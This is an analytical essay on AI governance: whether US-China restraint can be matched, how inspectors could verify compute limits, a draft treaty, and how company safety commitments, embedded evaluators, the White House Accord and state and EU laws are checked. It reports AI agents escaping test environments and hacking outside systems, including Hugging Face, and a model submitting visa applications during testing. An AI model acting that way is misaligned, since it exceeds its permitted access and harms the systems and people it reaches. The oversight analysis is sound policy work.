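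A board can use the race to the top for evaluators, incident reports and test methods by publishing enough detail for rivals to copy them. It should not expect the same pressure to slow any company down. Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day waiting period will be a better test of that than anything in the table so far, because the company may lose part of its lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind will each finish another frontier model soon, and outsiders can then ask whether either company delayed it.

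## Getting competing countries to match restraint

Even if OpenAI and Google DeepMind slow down as Anthropic has, Chinese developers can carry on. Many opponents of limits on American AI research therefore argue that American restraint gives China the lead. Their argument combines four claims: the American lead is small, Chinese developers would not slow down, a lead cannot make AI much safer, and coming second would be very harmful.

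### Would restraint hand China the lead?

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which is the bottom of Amodei's range.

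Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models with test scores. They take the score of the best Chinese model and look up when an American model first reached it. Using this method, Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

This method covers only released models. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points higher on the company's capability index than its best released one. At the two rates of progress calculated for Mythos Preview, that difference adds about five weeks or three months to the lead, though Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. A developer can also train a model to do well on popular tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

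Several American companies share this lead. If Anthropic alone pauses, OpenAI and Google are still ahead of China, so the argument is a weak objection to one company's delay. It applies to a law or joint pause that stops all the American companies.

Nobody outside China can be sure that its developers would continue if other countries held back. They have strong commercial reasons to continue, and by early December none was known to have delayed a model for safety reasons. But the Chinese government could probably stop them more easily than the US government could stop American companies. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public AI services that could influence opinion, which gives it some control over releases but not over training.

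A country's lead in AI allows more time for safety only if someone uses it for that purpose. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei proposed denying chips to autocracies and using the resulting buffer to build powerful AI more carefully. But a leading American company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American rivals long before the country lost its lead. Without a law or an agreement among them, the companies will probably use up the national lead racing each other.

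The Trump administration considers being second in AI very damaging. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. So far, though, China has been second by some months and has lost some customers and prestige but not its independence. The Soviet Union also survived being four years behind the United States in building an atomic bomb.

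Recursive self-improvement could make a short lead far more valuable. If AI systems did several years of research in six months, the leading country might gain a military advantage before its rival could respond. Bessent's warning is most plausible in that case, but so is the fear of losing control of the AI, and a country that cannot control its own models gains little from building them first.

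### How much of a nine-month lead can a country spend?

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and stop together. The length of the delay they can afford depends partly on what a Chinese rival learns by copying them:

delay = (L − g)/s − m

Here L is the lead in months, m is the lead the Americans want to keep, g is the progress the rival gains immediately by copying, and s is the rival's speed after copying relative to its speed before. The values for copying in the table are invented.

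| What the rival copies | Gain at once (g) | Speed afterwards (s) | Delay that uses up the lead | Delay that leaves three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Answers from American models | 2 months | 1 | 7 months | 4 months |
| Answers and secret research methods | 2 months | 1.25 | 5.6 months | 2.6 months |
| The weights of the best model | 9 months | Any | None | None |

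Preventing the copying in the third row would add 3.4 months to the tolerable delay, more than twice Anthropic's six weeks. American officials think copying is already widespread. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

The length of a possible delay depends just as much on the size of the lead. In the third row, a true lead of six months would allow a delay of about six days, and a lead of twelve months would allow five months. A government that knows only that the lead falls within Amodei's range cannot safely promise a long pause on its own. It could start with a short pause and extend it if Chinese progress proved slower than feared.

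### What the governments want

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a speech by Bessent, says that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

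The Trump administration is nevertheless talking to China about accidents. Bessent said in the speech that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the talks do not include a commitment to slow development. At Shenzhen, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the phrase means little until someone specifies the guardrails in writing.

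AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check what happens inside the other's command posts.

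Chinese officials sound more willing to coordinate. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address the risks together and keep the technology under human control. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

That month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

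Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce America's advantage. That may be partly true, since the country that is behind gains most when both stop. But an agreement made for selfish reasons would still have some value if each side could check that the other was keeping it. The *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that the fear of losing control is acceptable in official debate, but weaker evidence that Beijing would give anything up.

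Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

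The G20 is a useful place to try because both the United States and China belong to it. However, it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the compact will probably contain only what Trump and Xi both accept. Incident disclosure is the compact's most promising topic because the two countries have already agreed to alert each other.

### Amodei's offer to China

Amodei has suggested agreements of increasing ambition. The easiest would ban narrow dangerous uses of AI. The next would have the countries share tests of their models, and the hardest would limit recursive self-improvement.

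Competing countries could match each other's restraint in steps, each of which would need more checking than the last. A country loses little by giving up, for example, AI-designed pathogens, which could infect its own people. It can share test methods without revealing its models, but the test results are useful only if the other side believes them. A limit on AI self-improvement would need the most checking, because the work happens inside companies and could put a country that cheated ahead.

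On 6 December Amodei wrote that the American AI industry should not pause unless China joined a global pause. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of this "very low" but said "we should try". He thinks such a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

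Amodei thinks a looser global slowdown is more realistic. In it, democracies would adopt safety rules and hold China back with security measures and export controls, while China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. He also doubts that an agreed halt would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

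His condition allows some delay, since Anthropic had announced its own six-week delay only a week earlier, but it gives Beijing a veto over any longer American pause. A government that adopted his position would still have to decide what to do if it concluded its next model was too dangerous to build and China refused to stop.

### The incident hotline

On 25 September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

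A hotline could keep a country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had entered the network of a Chinese power company instead. Chinese engineers would have traced the intrusion to an American company with military contracts. A quick call explaining what had happened, with technical details the Chinese could check, might have prevented retaliation.

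EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government also cannot warn of an incident it doesn't know about. Anthropic, for example, learned of its intrusions months after the first one. A hotline therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report incidents quickly.

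Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. China has been less reliable in emergencies. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before a crisis. Monthly test calls about minor incidents would be an easy way to start.

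### What one country could check in another

Neither government will restrain its developers for long on the strength of the other's word. Four methods could provide evidence, and each has gaps.

| Method | How it works | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips they find | Chips sold before the records began, smuggled chips, and chips from factories outside the scheme |
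| Inspecting data centres | Inspectors visit declared sites, and others that look suspicious from satellite images or power use | Small sites, and sites hidden in factories or on military bases |
| Monitoring large training runs | The developer saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors repeat a random stretch to see whether it produces the next copy | A large run split into smaller ones, or training disguised as ordinary use |
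| Interviewing staff | Inspectors question researchers in private and protect those who report violations | People who are loyal, frightened or unknown to the inspectors, and research that AI systems do |

Inspectors have to count chips very accurately. Suppose a country has a million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, and inspectors find 99% of them. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 10,000 missing chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under four months. They would use roughly 14 megawatts of electricity, which would not stand out at a large factory.

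Reinforcement learning makes training runs harder to recognise. During this training, a model spends much of its time producing answers for a program to score, which looks similar to answering customers. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need access to the software as well as the building, and the developer would worry that they might steal its methods.

Interviews work best when many people know about a violation and some of them can safely speak. A Chinese researcher who reported a secret state project would risk prison, and an American with a security clearance might too. Interviews will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know the details. Evaluators inside companies would help for the same reasons interviews would, but neither government is likely to let the other choose them.

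All these methods become weaker as algorithms improve. The table shows how long 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ operations today. It ignores the chips' memory limits, which would slow the training. Scher and his co-authors use the slower rate of improvement, threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests about sixfold.

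| Time from now | Computation needed falls threefold a year | Computation needed falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 198 years | 198 years |
| 1 year | 66 years | 33 years |
| 3 years | 7 years | 11 months |
| 5 years | 10 months | 9 days |

An agreement that relies only on finding large data centres could therefore work well at first and fail within about five years. To last longer, it would have to cover ever smaller groups of chips or stop the algorithms from improving.

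### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In the MIRI proposal, Scher and colleagues try to do the second. They drafted a complete treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is one hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have exceeded the treaty's upper limit. The drafters chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

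Countries would first have to find the chips that already exist, with the help of sales records, intelligence agencies, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and later rely more on tamper-resistant devices built into them.

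The treaty would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and his co-authors call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative while better algorithms keep reducing the need for chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to monitor through interviews and intelligence work. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, would be exempt.

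An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty. Countries that broke it would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then other measures to disrupt their work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, one of the drafters lists destroying infrastructure as a possible penalty. That threat might deter a small country, but making it against China or the United States would risk a war between nuclear powers. The main penalty for either would therefore be that the other resumed its research.

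Its drafters admit that the treaty has serious costs:

- people would lose the benefits of more capable AI;
- the United States would give up its technological lead;
- inspections might leak sensitive information;
- industry and financial markets would suffer;
- governments could misuse the power to track researchers and control computing.

They reply to the last point that superintelligence could concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the treaty would create the surveillance long before it prevented the greater danger. Other countries would also have little say, although their citizens would share the risks and the lost benefits.

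The drafters believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. They warned that once an AI system could do a large part of AI research, the treaty would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained. Claude already leads a substantial share of Anthropic's research, so negotiators would probably need more intrusive rules than the draft contains.

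No government supports the full treaty. Scher and his co-authors suggest introducing it in stages, starting with openness and measures to build confidence. The first stage could include exchanging test methods and incident reports, as the United States and China now plan to do. Registering large data centres would be a sensible next step, because it would slow no one down and would make later limits easier to check.

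### What arms control achieved without trust

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles in less than four years. Each country sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, and kept a permanent team monitoring the gates of a missile factory in the other country. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty.

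Anthropic mentions this treaty in *When AI builds itself*, as Goldstein notes, but warns that such regimes took decades to build and that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Missiles were also easier to count, because a destroyed missile was gone, whereas a government can delete a model and secretly keep a copy.

Without inspections, a country can sign a treaty and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention came into force in 1975 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only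 in 1992.

Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose American companies' secrets. AI developers could make the same objections. Biological weapons are also hard to find because a small laboratory can use the same equipment for legitimate or forbidden work. Frontier AI training is easier to detect, as missile production is, because it still needs large buildings and thousands of chips. Better algorithms will reduce those needs and make training harder to detect.

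Inspections can fail too if they cover only the sites a government declares. Before 1991, Iraq worked on a nuclear weapon in buildings close to reactors that international inspectors regularly visited. Afterwards, the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites. An AI agreement would need such powers from the start, because a data centre is easier to build in secret than a uranium plant.

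Another way to deal with weak verification is to restrict only activities that other countries can detect. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Unable to agree, they joined Britain in banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which each country could detect from a distance, and still allowed underground tests. The arms race continued, but there was much less radioactive fallout.

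A comparable agreement on AI could limit the largest data centres and leave smaller ones unregulated. It would not stop anyone determined to cheat, and companies would put more effort into methods that need fewer chips. But it could slow the most expensive projects soon, even before there is a way to monitor every researcher.

### Export controls: more time, less trust

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has since tightened the rules, relaxed some of them and tightened them again. Goldstein argues that the American lead rests mainly on better access to computing power, which is the best reason to expect the controls to work.

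By a rough calculation, chip controls that leave a developer with half as many chips delay it by about seven and a half months if better methods cut the computation needed for a model by a factor of three each year. If the factor is six, the delay is less than five months. The delay stays about the same from year to year unless the gap in chips widens. That could be enough time for a useful pause, but only if American companies pause. If they use the extra lead to go faster, the controls do nothing for safety.

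Controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. The United States tightened its chip rules again just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) describes Xi calling for cooperation on AI while the two countries were still in dispute over chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs will test the improvement in relations. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind has good reason to see a proposed pause as part of the same plan.

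The talks in Shenzhen went ahead anyway, so controls do not rule out modest cooperation. A pause would require much more of China, which would have to stop while it was behind and short of chips, and accept that the Americans would still be ahead when the pause ended.

The export controls may also weaken verification in the long run. A few companies now make nearly all the world's advanced chips, which makes the chips easier to count. As these chips become harder for China to buy, it will invest more in its own factories, whose records foreigners cannot see. Smuggling also makes chips harder to count, because smuggled chips are not recorded accurately.

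The United States could offer to sell China chips in return for inspections. China could buy a fixed number each year if it installed them at registered sites, let inspectors count them and accepted limits on the largest training runs. American data centres would have to accept the same inspections. If China broke the terms, sales would stop. China could then keep the chips already delivered, so the first shipments should be small and the inspections should begin before they arrive.

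## Checking whether a commitment is kept

The United States and China would need inspectors to check each other's commitments because neither can see inside the other's data centres. The American public can't see inside American developers' data centres either, and most of what it knows about the developers' promises comes from what they choose to publish.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

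In July 2023 seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, and to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024.

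The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting disloyal insiders. They answered every question for every company, 480 answers in all, using only what the companies had published. Two researchers worked separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, nobody had defined what "protecting children" required.

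The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Frontier developers did better than the average suggests, because the average includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which mainly sell other software.

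Model weight security was the weakest area, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores work out to 17%.) Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats.

A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence that a company had kept its promise; the company may still have kept it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A company that kept 80% of its promises but published evidence for only two-thirds of those would score 53%, the same as a company that kept 53% and published evidence for all of those.

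The scores can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Most companies that make no audio or images received full marks for labelling such content. The study also cannot show how much of their work the companies would have done without the commitments.

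Wang and her co-authors recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would show it has done so. They also suggest that companies report on each commitment after six months, which the White House did not ask for in 2023.

The Future of Life Institute published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. An independent panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, three of which appear in the table. "Existential safety" is roughly how well a company has prepared to keep control of far more capable AI.

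| Company | Overall | Sharing information | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

The three companies with the highest overall grades scored best on sharing information and worst on existential safety. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is not neutral, and the grades depend on what the reviewers think a responsible company should do. The grades are therefore a weaker test of whether companies kept their own promises than the scores from Wang and colleagues.

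The index records weakened and withdrawn commitments, which a compliance score can miss because a company that withdraws a promise before it becomes inconvenient has not broken it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

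### What each kind of check can do

| Check | What the checker sees | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may publish | Power over the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own reports | Everything, if it looks | The company | Whatever it likes | Complete |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Anthropic | Its findings, after narrow redactions | None |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | What each agreement covers | OpenAI | Their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential details and ask for delays | None |
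| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company's safety controls | The company | The Accord does not say | None, but they report to a board committee |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The state | Mostly general information | Fines |
| European Commission | Models and documents it asks for | The EU | Its decisions, without trade secrets | Fines and limits on sales in the EU |
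| Staff | Whatever their jobs show them | The company hires them | Little, unless the law protects them | They can refuse their own tasks |

The company's managers and directors decide whether research stops. The outsiders in the table can reveal a problem or make it expensive, and the Commission can keep a model off the European market, but none of them can halt a training run.

Self-reporting deserves some credit, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their own intrusions in the summer of 2026. But Anthropic searched for its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, and self-reporting misses intrusions that a company never looks for.

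### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see models mainly in the weeks before release. OpenAI, for example, has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. An embedded evaluator can also follow tests and internal use, where there are no customers to notice a problem.

METR tried a limited version early in 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning those models write as they work.

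On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, on terms explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Four assessors may notice more problems than one would, but they could all miss a problem that falls outside every agreed scope.

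Continuing access makes some promises much easier to check. Suppose a company forbids its researchers from using a new model for 14 days, and they break the rule on two of those days. A visitor who examines the records for three days chosen at random has a 40% chance of catching them. A resident evaluator who can read all the records should catch them every time, unless someone has altered the records.

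Before these agreements, METR had to rely more on what a company chose to give it. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which Anthropic had supplied or arranged. Employee-like access should let an evaluator look for documents that staff have not thought to offer or would rather not show.

A company's power to redact an evaluator's report may matter more than its power to veto it. METR said in its spring report that, except where noted, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions. In its October assessment of research at Anthropic, METR warned that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers cannot judge that evidence, but they know it is missing. Any agreement with an evaluator should protect the evaluator's right to say how much a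 redaction matters.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Bank examiners, though, work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop a practice, and the bank cannot remove them. METR can only publish its findings, so a board that wants a stronger check could promise that the company will not end an evaluator's access without six months' notice, or require a public answer to every serious finding.

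*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An auditor usually compares what a company does with a written standard, whereas an evaluator may look for dangers that no standard mentions. Developers need both, because an auditor can find that a company followed every rule and still miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

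Funding and security affect how far anyone can trust an evaluator. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should not depend on any one developer's fees. It also disclosed two security incidents earlier in the year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access is another target for anyone who wants a developer's secrets, and should meet the same security requirements as the developer's own staff.

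### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the text, which sets out four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they behave, during training and after release. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
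2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This structure is sensible, and banks use a similar one. Each layer checks the one before it, and the people in the last layer can give the chief executive orders. But a board committee is no guarantee. OpenAI has had one for safety and security since 2024, yet the leaders who first responded to the Hugging Face break-in had not learned what the early signs in May meant.

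The Accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalty for a company that does nothing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that companies "should" establish the four layers, and that Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The Accord also asks for little that is new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of its practices, and that the leading laboratories' existing guardrails had not always worked.

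The companies added dates on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

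These dates make the Accord much easier to check, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have a month before the board committee met, and the standards it was supposed to check might not exist until the day of the meeting. The committee will therefore probably have no audit to read at its first review. The official wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also leaves each company to write its own minimum standards.

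The Accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is a good one. A company could hire a firm that depends on it for consulting work, or limit the audit to controls it knows are sound. The administration could prevent this by requiring each company to publish its auditor's name and fees, any other business between the two, and the audit's terms of reference.

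The task force has some influence beyond the text. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this first action to an Anthropic model that, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications during testing.

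The government can hurt a company that displeases it, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But that penalty followed a dispute about weapons and surveillance, not a broken safety promise. A company that cannot predict what the government will punish has more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to keep its promises exactly.

### What the law requires

Three laws place direct duties on frontier developers. New York's is due to take effect in January 2027.

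| Law | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; don't punish certain whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
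| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own framework of rules, but the state can punish the developer for breaking them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can still change its framework, and even weaken it, without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

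The American fines are small. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Under the EU's rule, the same company could face a fine of $1.5 billion. The state laws probably work more through embarrassment and lawsuits than through fines, since an official finding of a violation would help anyone suing the company for damages.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

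Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the strongest of the three laws does not apply to the stage at which the 2026 intrusions happened. If the Commission wins, it could fine a company for how it runs its tests, but a developer that stopped selling in Europe could keep training models in the United States.

A developer could comply with all three laws, give up little, and still build a model that nobody can control, because none of the laws sets a level of danger at which training must stop. Amodei's proposed federal law would fill that gap by letting the government or licensed testers block internal training. The three laws do not yet require frontier developers to get permission before starting a training run.

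### Staff who object, leave or lose their jobs

Employees often know about a broken promise before anyone else does. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times revealed on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings made months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The staff who knew about the problem lacked the authority to act on it.

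Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

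Resignations like these are useful warnings but poor evidence of whether a particular promise was kept, because people who leave are usually still bound by confidentiality and can speak more freely about a culture than about a document. Robinson's resignation deserves more weight than most because he oversaw reports that outsiders rely on heavily and knew what went into them.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

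The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the messages are not public. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it should know. OpenAI has a legitimate need to protect its secrets, and employees cannot have an unlimited right to share them. The effect on other staff may be much the same whoever is right. Engineers who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably say less, and evaluators rely on them to point out where to look.

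The law offers employees only partial protection. SB 53 protects those whose work involves assessing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues with the power to act. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who reported the same danger to an evaluator could be unprotected.

OpenAI's agreement with METR, announced about a month after the dismissals, was a chance to fix this. A developer that gives evaluators access could publish a short rule on what staff may tell them, promise not to punish anyone who follows it, and let an outsider review the dismissal of anyone who had recently spoken to the evaluators. The review would also protect the company, which could use it to show that a dismissal had nothing to do with safety.

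### Do voluntary schemes hold back the law?

Critics of voluntary schemes say they let governments appear active while avoiding legislation, and the Accord is good evidence for this view. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who had also signed, called the document only "a start".

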